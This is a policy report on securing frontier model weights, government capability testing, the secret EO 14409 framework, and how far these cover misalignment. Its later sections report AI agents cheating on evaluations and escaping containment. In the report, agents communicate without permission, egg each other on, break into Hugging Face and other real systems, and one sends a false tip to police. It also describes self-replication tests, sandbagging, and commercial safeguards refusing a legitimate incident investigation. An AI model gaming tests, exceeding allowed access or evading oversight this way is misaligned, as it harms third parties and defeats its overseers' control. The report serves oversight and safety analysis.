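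### Who has to secure their weights?

US export law contained a rule about weights for less than two years. In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule added an entry to the control list, ECCN 4E091, for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. BIS would have reviewed licence applications with a presumption of denial, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Companies were supposed to comply from 15 May 2025, but BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told enforcement officials not to apply the rule, as Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports. BIS repealed the whole rule, including the entry on weights, in November 2026.

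Enforcing the export-control entry would have done little to prevent theft, because the entry was meant to govern transfers that the owner chose to make. It also covered only what the Bureau of Industry and Security called "closed-weight" models, so a developer that might have needed a licence to send its weights to a data centre abroad could have published them without one.

Current US policy relies on offering companies help. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) deals mostly with the government's own use of AI, but in section 4(c) the president told defence, energy and intelligence officials to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" by 3 October. Agencies may share threat intelligence, take part in simulated attacks, and help vet staff and protect data centres. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official, and Christopher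 Covino had proposed voluntary support from the NSA in *After Mythos*.

This help could be valuable because the government has experience and records that companies lack, and Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough to keep out a determined state's agents. But a developer may decline the offer, and section 4(c) doesn't set a minimum level of security.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The act presumes such risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The requirement applies to American companies that offer their models in Europe, but the act does not specify which attackers the protection must stop.

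California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain, among other things, how they "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". The state can penalise a company that breaks its promises, but the company chooses how much to promise. A company that promised to protect its weights from criminals, but said openly that it could not protect them from national governments, would meet this requirement.

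The standard security clause in American defence contracts protects sensitive government information on a contractor's computers. It doesn't cover a commercial model's weights merely because the Pentagon is a customer. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to write security requirements for the AI it acquires. These could cover weights more directly, but they would not bind a developer that sold nothing to the Pentagon.

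None of these rules names SL4 or SL5 as a minimum. According to Faisal, Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that developers could do much more and should be required to.

### Copying without theft

Moonshot AI published the full weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. The model ranked fourth in the world on one broad index of AI ability, a little behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. Guarding any one copy of published weights would be pointless. Open-weight models are also easier to manipulate and harder to oversee, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026). Someone who wants a model without safeguards may therefore not need to steal one.

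Weight security can therefore keep from the public only abilities that the best closed models have and the best open models lack, and only until the open models catch up. Rosen and Covino estimate that China, where many of the strongest open models come from, is seven to eight months behind the United States. In the example above, copying the weights would take more than four and a half of those months.

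Open release makes theft less important for ordinary commercial models, but developers also hold models that may have no equivalent on the internet. attacksurfaceai describes internal models that have no safeguards, and others that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave or to be as dangerous as possible, to study the results. The newsletter proposes that developers first protect these models to at least SL4, instead of trying to raise the whole company's security at once. That seems sensible, partly because a tight cap on outgoing data would cause the least trouble for these models.

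Distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, is a second way around weight security because it uses the answers a model gives customers and doesn't require access to its weights. In April 2026, the White House accused China of doing this on an "industrial" scale (GovExec, 2026). In September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA said that six China-based companies had targeted Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

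RAND's levels include a few defences against distillation, such as a limit on the number of queries from one account, but a company with thousands of accounts can stay below the limit on each. Distillation copies a model less completely than theft does, since the new model may be weaker than the original. But the new model may not keep the original's refusals, and the first developer has no more control over it than over a stolen copy.

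Weight security also does not prevent a lawful owner from training a misaligned model, releasing one too early, or using one to harm people.

### When the model is the thief

Thiergart and colleagues list an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the company as a kind of insider, one that older security manuals did not have to consider. A copy on outside servers would be a clear case of loss of control.

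Most of the barriers against a spy would also hinder a model trying to copy out its own weights. It would have to get the same 1.4 terabytes through the same cap and obtain the same approvals from two people. The draft standard says that the defences against states and against misaligned models overlap substantially, although its first version contains no defences designed specifically against misaligned models. The isolated network at SL5 would prevent copying and also stop a model running inside it from reaching any outside computer.

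Defenses against human insiders only partly apply to AI models. Employers can interview a person and check references, but a model has no personal history to investigate. A model may also help write or operate the security system meant to contain it. attacksurfaceai warns that if developers use AI to assess the risks of their internal models, the models might collude.

A misaligned model could do harm without its weights leaving the developer's servers, by sabotaging research or by misleading users through answers that the cap allows. Weight security would not reveal or correct the aims that made the model dangerous, so the developer would have to discover them some other way.

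### The price of secrecy

Work at SL5 would be unpleasant and slow. Thiergart and colleagues would ban wireless devices from the secure areas and let only the most strictly vetted people enter unescorted. Large amounts of data would have to be moved between sites on encrypted disks, which might make it impossible to train one model across several data centres. RAND's specialists disagreed most about measures like these, and some wanted to restrict access to the weights to a few dozen people at most.

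A company that adopted all of this alone would fall behind its competitors. This is a good argument for a legal minimum, because it would apply to every developer. More modestly, the project behind the SL5 draft wants developers to start now on the parts that take longest to build, such as suitable buildings and chips, so that they can switch to full security within six months of deciding to.

Secrecy could also keep out people who look for other dangers. Researchers who study a model's internal workings need access to its weights, and under the SL5 draft they would have to work inside the most restricted area. Outside evaluators would need the developer's permission, which it could refuse on security grounds. Foreign researchers would be worse off if developers came to rely on government security clearances, which the United States generally gives only to its own citizens. Anthropic's foreign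 staff lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June for a similar reason.

Much outside testing, however, requires only sending a model questions and reading its answers, and the draft would still allow both to cross the security boundary. An evaluator who needed more could work on site with an escort. Rosen and Covino ask for tighter security and also want CAISI, the government's testing centre, to examine internal models, so they evidently think the two are compatible. That is probably true if the terms of access are settled before the restrictions take effect. Otherwise, an evaluator would have to negotiate with a company that could reasonably refuse on security grounds.

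Securing model weights could either reduce or intensify racing. *AI Security Priorities* warns that theft could wipe out years of technological advantage and make a race worse. A developer also gains little by slowing down for safety if a rival can steal its latest model and continue from there. Good security would make a pause more worthwhile but, like the lead from chip controls, would not oblige anyone to take one.

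A government that can't copy its rival's best model might put more money into building its own. It would also know less about what the rival had, and might assume the worst. Inspections could reassure it, but they would bring foreign officials close to the secured weights.

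## What does government testing of frontier models look for?

Decisions about how closely to guard a model and whether to release it depend on knowing what it can do. Developers test their own models, but they lack the government's classified knowledge of weapons and foreign hackers, and they want to sell the models. American officials therefore run tests too, mostly for abilities that would help someone attack a computer network or build a weapon.

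### How a capability test works

The developer first gives the testers access to the model, ideally some weeks before release. The testers usually want a version with weak safeguards or none, because a model that refuses to write attack code scores zero on a hacking test even if it could have written the code. A user may later get past the refusal, or someone who steals the model may remove it, so the testers remove it first and measure the worst case. They can test the safeguards separately by trying to break them.

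Specialists then give the model tasks that resemble steps in a real attack. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, uses narrow tasks that each test a specific skill, at four levels of difficulty. It also uses "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model must plan and carry out a long attack by itself. Hacking is easier to test than biology because an attempt to break in either succeeds or fails. Testers can't have volunteers make a pathogen, so they ask the model about laboratory procedures or have people attempt harmless work that needs similar skills. A high score on these tests is only indirect evidence of danger.

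A score also means little without knowing how well people would do without the model. Testers call the improvement the model provides "uplift". Suppose 4 of 20 volunteers complete a task with a search engine, while 9 of another 20 succeed with the model's help. The success rate rises from 20 to 45 per cent, an uplift of 25 percentage points. But with such small groups the margin of error is about 28 points either way, so the model might have made no difference. Halving the margin would take four times as many volunteers, and testing them takes time when the developer wants to release the model. In November 2026, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, asked for public comments on a draft guide to such measurements, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

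Some tests have to take place in classified facilities because their questions would reveal what officials fear or because the correct answers are secret.

### Who tests American models?

In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI made the first agreements, promising the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) access to major new models before and after release. In October 2024, President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which made the institute the government's main contact for voluntary testing and gave it 180 days to pursue tests of at least two unreleased frontier models. The tests were to cover whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, carry out malicious behaviour autonomously, or automate the development of other models with such abilities.

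NSM-25 assigned testing in some fields to the agencies that hold the relevant secrets. It directed the NSA to develop classified tests for cyber threats and the Energy Department to develop tests for nuclear and radiological threats. A month later, the institute set up the TRAINS Taskforce, which brings together specialists from these and other agencies.

The nuclear work shows why a company can't do all of this alone. Under US law, information about nuclear weapon design is secret from the moment it is created, whoever creates it. Most of an AI company's staff aren't allowed to know the right answers, so they can't write a proper test or recognise a dangerous reply. In 2024, specialists from the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains the country's warheads, began testing Anthropic's Claude in a top-secret environment. They later gave Anthropic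 an unclassified list of warning signs, which the company used to build a filter for conversations about nuclear weapons. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the filter was 96 per cent accurate in preliminary tests, but those tests used artificial conversations, which are probably easier to sort than real ones.

The Trump administration kept the testing centre but renegotiated its agreements to fit the administration's AI policy. On 5 May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. Developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, welcomed the agreements in Nextgov/FCW's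 *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*, which suggests the industry did not find the terms burdensome.

Forty evaluations is a respectable number for a small office, but NIST did not list them, and outsiders can't tell how thorough they were or whether any developer changed a model as a result. In late 2024, the institute and its British counterpart published tests of American models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The centre's best-known reports since then are on Chinese models. One, published by NIST, found that Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it was released in November 2025, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1.

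In June 2026, officials told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. A report on another Chinese model still came out the following month. By November, the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). That could speed up decisions, but it would make it harder for the centre to publish a result that embarrassed the administration or a company it favoured.

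### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Its third section set a 60-day deadline for a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for developers.

The benchmark measures only "advanced cyber capabilities". The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA lead its development and set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model has crossed it, after consulting CISA, other defence officials, and the White House's cyber and science advisers. The Commerce Department is only consulted on the design of the process, and the director need not consult it about individual models. Four weeks earlier, Commerce had presented CAISI as the industry's primary contact for testing.

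A developer that takes part goes through three steps:

1. It asks the government whether a model under development is covered.
2. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners".
3. It works with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could hand over a model a few days before its partners receive it and still meet the order's terms. An earlier plan allowed 90 days for review, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity*. Theo Bearman, a specialist quoted in Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, warns that outside evaluators have already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time companies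 gave them. He also wants the framework to set out how companies should act on the findings. Section 3 does not require developers to fix a fault or delay a release, and it states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence.

Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* contrasts the capability threshold with the computing thresholds the government used to rely on. The capability threshold is better in one respect, because it would still cover a developer that achieved the same hacking ability with a tenth of the computing power. This answers part of Gupta and Reddie's objection to counting chips. However, a company can't know its score on a secret benchmark until the government tells it, whereas it can calculate its training compute in advance.

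The order leaves wide gaps. For example, it would not cover a model that was excellent at virology but mediocre at hacking. Bearman would extend it to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear abilities, and to the ability to speed up AI research. CAISI can still test for some of these under its own agreements, but its findings do not give a model covered status. In 2024, NSM-25 had called for a broader set of tests.

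Models that a company keeps for internal use are another gap. A developer may submit a model still in development, but the period of government access depends on a planned release. Joe O'Brien, also of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, wants the NSA to consider internal models explicitly, since companies may never release some of them.

Mondaq suggests that taking part may be close to compulsory in practice, since a company that stays out risks official scrutiny and damage to its reputation. The licence requirement that Commerce imposed on Anthropic ten days after the order made that risk credible. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that OpenAI worked closely with the government before the general release of GPT-5.6 in July, and that Google said it had shared its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. Such pressure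 works on large companies that want good relations with Washington, but it might have little effect on a company that cared less about those relations.

### The unpublished framework

An official said the framework was ready by the 1 August deadline, but the White House wouldn't disclose its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, officials went through the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that companies outside the process, researchers and allied governments could only guess what it contained. In a post that Forlini quotes, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

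Protect Democracy, a nonprofit organisation, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), it argues that the executive branch is choosing which companies may release products, and which customers get them, without any legislation authorising this. The first documents arrived within two weeks. According to Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, they ran to 132 pages, nearly all blacked out.

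On 30 October the government refused to release anything more. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's letter and its list of the 30 withheld records, which total 60 pages. The framework is a seven-page Word document dated 31 July. A draft executive order from May, which the government cites as the record on its legal authority, takes up another seven pages. The remaining 46 pages are messages sent to AI companies between 25 June and 17 September that identify trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model.

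The list shows that officials were clearing individual recipients more than a month before they finished the framework, and at least one model had evidently been treated as covered.

The government's main reason for withholding the framework is harder to reconcile with its earlier statements. It cites the national-security exemption, which applies only to properly classified information. But section 3 classifies the benchmarking process, not the framework, and in August an official told Axios that being unclassified didn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Either someone classified the framework later or the official was speaking imprecisely. As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's grounds for withholding it.

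Secrecy also affects competition. Stan (2026) points out in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A large company can prepare a model for review months ahead, while a small one may not know it will need to.

### A published test: Kimi K3

CAISI and AISI published a joint assessment of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026. They had no early access to the model. Moonshot had launched it as an online service a week before and planned to publish its weights four days later, so the testers had to work quickly. They ran only some of their cyber tests because of how the service was set up, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

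The first test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. The model receives a known vulnerability and tries to turn it into a working attack. It earns credit for each stage it reaches, from triggering the faulty code and crashing the program to running any code on the target, which is the most serious outcome. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking. But Kimi K3 never reached the last stage.

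The second test, "The Last Ones", used the simulated company network that takes a human expert about 20 hours to cross. It has about 20 machines, and a complete attack takes 32 steps. Testers gave each model a foothold in the network and up to 100 million tokens of text. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average.

| Result | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable US models |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities turned into full control of the target, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
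| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two best |

Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent, and six in ten with a rate from 26 to 88 per cent. The average step reached is better evidence of a gap because it also counts how far the failed attempts got.

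A low success rate is less reassuring if an attacker can keep trying. If one attempt in ten succeeds and the attempts are independent, 22 attempts give about a 90 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9^22 ≈ 0.90). On a real network, the first few failures might alert the defenders. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately built in a route for the attack. NIST therefore concludes only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself when someone directs it to and gives it a way in.

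The testers also scored the models on a common scale of cyber ability, on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. For example, a 400-point gain would raise a model's chance of solving a task from 20 per cent (odds of 1 to 4) to about 71 per cent (10 to 4). Kimi K3's score is especially uncertain because it is based on ExploitBench alone, whereas the other models' scores draw on more tests.

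Woodward and Rogoyski note that the results do not compare Kimi K3 with the American models as customers ordinarily get them, because the testers switched off the system-level safeguards that the public versions of the American models have. Kimi K3's own safeguards were in place and did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

That comparison was right for measuring what each model could do, and it is relevant to a jailbroken or stolen American model. But it is a poor guide to which model would help an ordinary criminal more, because a stronger model that refuses may be less useful than a weaker one that complies, especially if the weaker one's weights are public. The test also did not measure uplift, since no group of people attempted the same attacks with and without the model.

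Even so, the report is a good example of what a government can publish. It gives the number of attempts, the token limit and the method's main weaknesses, but no instructions for attacking a network. Anyone with access to the models can repeat the ExploitBench part. The government has published nothing similar about the EO 14409 benchmark.

### Should the thresholds be secret?

The strongest reason to keep tests secret is that good test material can be dangerous. A realistic set of questions about nerve agents would be a partial guide to making them. The NSA can also use what it knows about foreign hackers' current methods in a classified benchmark, which it would never reveal in a public test. And if the tasks stayed secret, developers could not train a model to do badly on just those tasks while leaving the ability intact.

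But errors in a secret test can go unnoticed for a long time. Suppose a benchmark had 100 tasks and a threshold of 60, and 20 of the tasks were faulty and rejected correct solutions. A model that could solve 70 per cent of the working tasks would score 56 and escape coverage, although it would have scored about 70 if every task had worked. Outside researchers would probably find the faulty tasks if the benchmark were public. If it were classified, the model's developer might notice a problem but would have little reason to report an error that had kept its model out of coverage.

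Jake Taylor, who set up the American testing centre, argues for the opposite approach in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026). He calls for safety benchmarks that are "public and interpretable", because AI abilities are growing faster than anyone's capacity to check them. Public benchmarks would suit many tests of reliability or ordinary hacking, but publishing tests of nuclear weapons design would be reckless. Public tasks also tend to end up in training data, after which a high score may reflect memorised answers.

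These arguments apply to different parts of the system. There are good reasons to keep the tasks and the threat intelligence behind them secret. The reasons are much weaker for the rules on how long the government keeps a model, who may see it and how a developer can dispute a decision, because knowing those rules would not help anyone build a weapon. Officials could also publish the kinds of ability that count towards the threshold, and how often the benchmark gives inconsistent results, without revealing any of the tasks.

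In October 2026, the Federation of American Scientists proposed a way to check the secret parts of this testing. The NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside has the expertise and access to catch its mistakes. Under the proposal, the Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers they would assess. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. There are currently no public criteria for trusted partners, so NIST would publish some.

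This improvement would cost little and would probably catch faulty tasks like those in the example above. It would be less useful against pressure from the Defense Department. The centres would be independent of AI companies, but the department would appoint them, already pays them and includes the NSA. A laboratory can tell the NSA that a test is broken, but it may be slower to object if officials use a sound test to favour one company over another. Bearman's suggestion to give qualified outside evaluators access would bring in people with fewer ties to the government, though some would depend on developers instead.

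### Military and surveillance uses

In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argued that the focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons draws attention away from AI that armed forces already use for surveillance and for choosing targets. Commercial models contain personal data from their training material, and that data could help an adversary as well as the government that buys the models. A model can also pass every weapons test and still be too unreliable to help choose bombing targets. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* similarly objects that the August framework, judging by leaks, does not seem to address many of the core concerns about AI safety, including harmful abilities that governments may use.

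EO 14409 is a partial exception to the original criticism because its benchmark covers hacking instead of weapons of mass destruction. But hacking raises the same difficulty about government use. The NSA breaks into foreign networks as part of its job, so a model with exceptional hacking ability is both a danger the agency has to assess and a tool it might want. Under the framework, the NSA can get access before almost anyone else. Bearman wants the government to use covered models for defence during the 30 days. That is sensible for finding and repairing weak points in hospitals and power grids, but it gives the agency that judges the danger an interest in the model's success.

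Many of the military and surveillance harms fall short of mass death or a lasting loss of human control, so their absence from the tests does not by itself make the tests a poor substitute for catastrophic-risk governance. A capability test would also be ill-suited to addressing them, because the same skill at recognising faces can help find a missing child or track a dissident, and the test score would be the same. Limits on such uses have to bind the agencies that buy and operate the model.

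## Do government tests and rules cover misalignment?

A hacking test measures what a model could do for a spy or a criminal, but it doesn't indicate whether the model would break into a computer that nobody had asked it to attack. In the summer of 2026, models from several American developers broke into computers that nobody had asked them to attack, mostly while the companies were testing them.

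### Ability and tendency

When testing a model's hacking ability, testers remove its safeguards and look for its best results, because a single success proves the ability. Misalignment testers need to know how often a model acts against its instructions in ordinary work. Removing safeguards or pushing the model unusually hard may change that behaviour.

Serious misbehaviour can also be rare. Suppose a model goes badly wrong in one task out of 10,000. A tester who watches 1,000 tasks has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no failures (0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.90). To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is no higher than one in 10,000, the tester would need about 30,000 tasks without a failure, since 0.9999^30,000 ≈ 0.05. At a rate of one in 10,000, a company running a million tasks a day would have about 100 failures a day.

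Misalignment is also harder to score because it is a gap between what a model did and what people intended, so the scorer has to establish the intention. For example, OpenAI had told the agents in its July tests to break into software, and their fault was attacking the wrong party's software.

Even 30,000 clean results are reassuring only if the model behaves the same way outside tests. Frontier models can often recognise a test, and a model that behaved well whenever it suspected it was being tested would pass any number of tests.

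Some of the best evidence of misalignment is in training records, which a tester who receives only the finished model never sees. After its models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, OpenAI reviewed its training records. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that elaborate cheating had become more common during one of the training runs behind the main model involved, and that training had then reinforced it. An outside tester might have caught the model cheating but could not have traced the cheating to its training.

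Apollo Research argued in May 2026 that evaluators need deeper access to a model's internal workings ("white-box" access) to keep their loss-of-control tests up to date. A developer can give this access much more easily to people working on site than to an agency that has the model for a few weeks.

### Where capability tests help

A model can't do more harm than its abilities allow. One that could not find unknown software flaws would never have reached Hugging Face, however badly its training had gone. A low hacking score is therefore evidence against one kind of disaster, even if officials know nothing about the model's aims. But the test is less reassuring now that the strongest models usually get all the way across a simulated company network. A low score was also never evidence against harm that requires no hacking, which the benchmark under EO 14409 does not measure.

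Britain's AISI has tested abilities more closely connected to loss of control. Its *RepliBench* (2025) covers what a model would need to do to copy itself and survive: obtain money and computing power, get its weights out, set itself up on other machines and stay there. The best of the five models had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 task groups. The models, which are now well behind the frontier, struggled with steps such as passing identity checks, so AISI concluded that none was yet a credible threat.

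Capability tests can fail if a model is misaligned, because it might hide what it can do. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), AISI's researchers had one team train some models to underperform on purpose and another team try to find them. The second team could not reliably tell these models from ordinary ones. Brief training on a correct example brought out the hidden ability, but it sometimes raised the ordinary models' scores too. Testers who want to rule out hidden abilities may therefore need permission to retrain a model, which most access agreements are not known to offer.

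### British and American testers

AISI kept loss of control on its research agenda when the British government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It has also tested directly for misalignment. In its *Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), AISI gave four frontier models simulated jobs as coding assistants inside an AI company and checked whether they sabotaged safety research. It found no confirmed sabotage, though two Claude models often openly refused to do the work. Both could also tell a test from real use when asked, so the result is weaker evidence of how they would behave in a real job.

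CAISI has had a narrower brief. When the Commerce Department renamed CAISI in June 2025, it told the centre to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". In its better-known public work, the closest thing to a misalignment study is a 2025 research note on cheating, which described agents that looked up answers online or exploited faults in the scoring. CAISI was mainly worried that cheating would make scores meaningless. A few months later, a search for test answers was one of the main causes of the Hugging Face intrusion.

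| | CAISI (United States) | AISI (Britain) |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | National-security risks, chiefly cyber, biological and chemical | Serious risks from advanced AI, including loss of control |
| Published tests bearing on misalignment | Cheating by agents during evaluations | Self-copying, hidden abilities, sabotage of safety research |
| Main results | Some agents cheat, which distorts their scores | Self-copying skills growing; hidden abilities hard to detect; no confirmed sabotage |
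| Power to block a release | None | None |

The comparison covers only what the two bodies have made public. American officials told CAISI in June 2026 to pause its public reports, and the NSA does its testing in secret. In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) described safety measures that the administration and the companies were developing privately. Some of that work may deal with deception or loss of control, so the limited public record doesn't show that the US government is ignoring these problems.

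There is some evidence that official tests still did not routinely cover misalignment in October. In a letter that month, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds asked for federal testing sites that would look for escapes from test environments and "other autonomous rule-breaking behavior" (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). Senators can ask for non-public briefings, and they would have had less reason to write if they knew that such tests were already routine.

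Secret testing is also less useful for misalignment than for weapons. A secret benchmark on nerve agents still protects people if officials act on the result. But researchers learn how to make models safer largely by comparing failures, and a developer can't learn from a failure that the NSA found in a rival's model and kept secret.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. It had meant to keep many of the agents in these runs apart from one another and off the internet, but they found ways around both restrictions. The trouble continued in July, when OpenAI used one of these models in tests of hacking ability:

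| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a message for other agents during training |
| 26 May | An agent gets unintended internet access |
| Late May | A team at OpenAI notices some of this activity |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents cause an outage |
| 8 July | Agents are back on the internet after OpenAI rebuilds the affected system |
| 10–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
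| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by an unidentified AI agent |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring flags unusual activity, and an investigation begins |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face caught the intruders without help from OpenAI or any government. It had also informed law enforcement by the time it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), so the authorities knew about the break-in by 16 July at the latest. They could know whose models had done it by 21 July, eight weeks after the first unintended internet access.

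Hugging Face at first thought the agents were a human attacker's tools. Its ordinary security monitoring detected the intrusion and its staff stopped it, which is some evidence that defences against enemies also work against misaligned models. But when the company tried to analyse the attack records with leading commercial models, their safeguards against misuse blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, instead.

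None of the four national-security tools applied. OpenAI was using its own chips in its own research systems, and nobody had stolen its weights. Pre-release testing would probably have missed the main model because it was a prototype for internal use. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part on a smaller scale, and OpenAI had worked with the government before putting GPT-5.6 on general sale. A hacking test could have shown officials that GPT-5.6 could do something like this, but not that it would do so.

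A test of one agent might also have underestimated the danger. The agents pooled discoveries and divided work across separate test runs, so together they could do more than any one alone, though some complained that others were getting in their way. When one hesitated to run unauthorised code at Hugging Face, another told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes.

The investigators were private. The security company CrowdStrike helped establish what the agents had done, and two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, looked into why (OpenAI, 2026). Two METR staff members and a Redwood contractor produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

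OpenAI traced the behaviour to four tendencies: cheating to get a better score, refusing to give up on tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting one another's goals. The hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed, but they kept attacking Hugging Face because they believed the scoring also checked how they had found the answer. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this.

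Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people running the test rather than the models, which they say "did what they had been instructed to do". OpenAI's containment did fail, but the agents' written reasoning shows that some recognised a limit before they crossed it. One described the attack as "arguably unauthorized", and another noted that its instructions concerned the test target and not Hugging Face. Such reasoning is an imperfect record of how a model reaches a decision, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the agents were simply following orders.

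Whether the intrusion was a loss of control depends on the definition. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for cases in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. Oversight did fail for several weeks, but once OpenAI understood what was happening, it could stop the tests, switch off the prototype and secure its weights. Under this report's stricter definition, in which people can no longer reliably do those things, the intrusion was a warning rather than a loss of control.

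### Governments hear late

The Australian government waited much longer for news. An OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, but the government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). No Australian agency appears to have traced the breach to OpenAI before then. The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable". None of the American tools required OpenAI to inform the Australian government.

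Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

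In the Claude incidents, the models behaved badly in the real world because they believed they were being tested. Researchers usually worry about the reverse, that a model will behave well because it suspects a test. A tester who told a model that nothing was real would learn little about how it behaves when it knows its actions have consequences.

British government testers reported a separate incident involving Claude, which suggests that officials can find such problems when they run tests themselves. But in October, Anthropic disclosed further unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In one case, in July, a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police objected to a two-month delay in detecting and reporting it.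 Here too, no national-security tool applied, and Anthropic itself decided to cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations.

Google, Meta and other companies have reported similar escapes. Nobody knows how many there were, and the wide range of estimates is a sign of poor monitoring. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that many researchers at the companies think hundreds or even thousands may have happened over the summer. The senators' letter says OpenAI's staff may have missed "tens of thousands."

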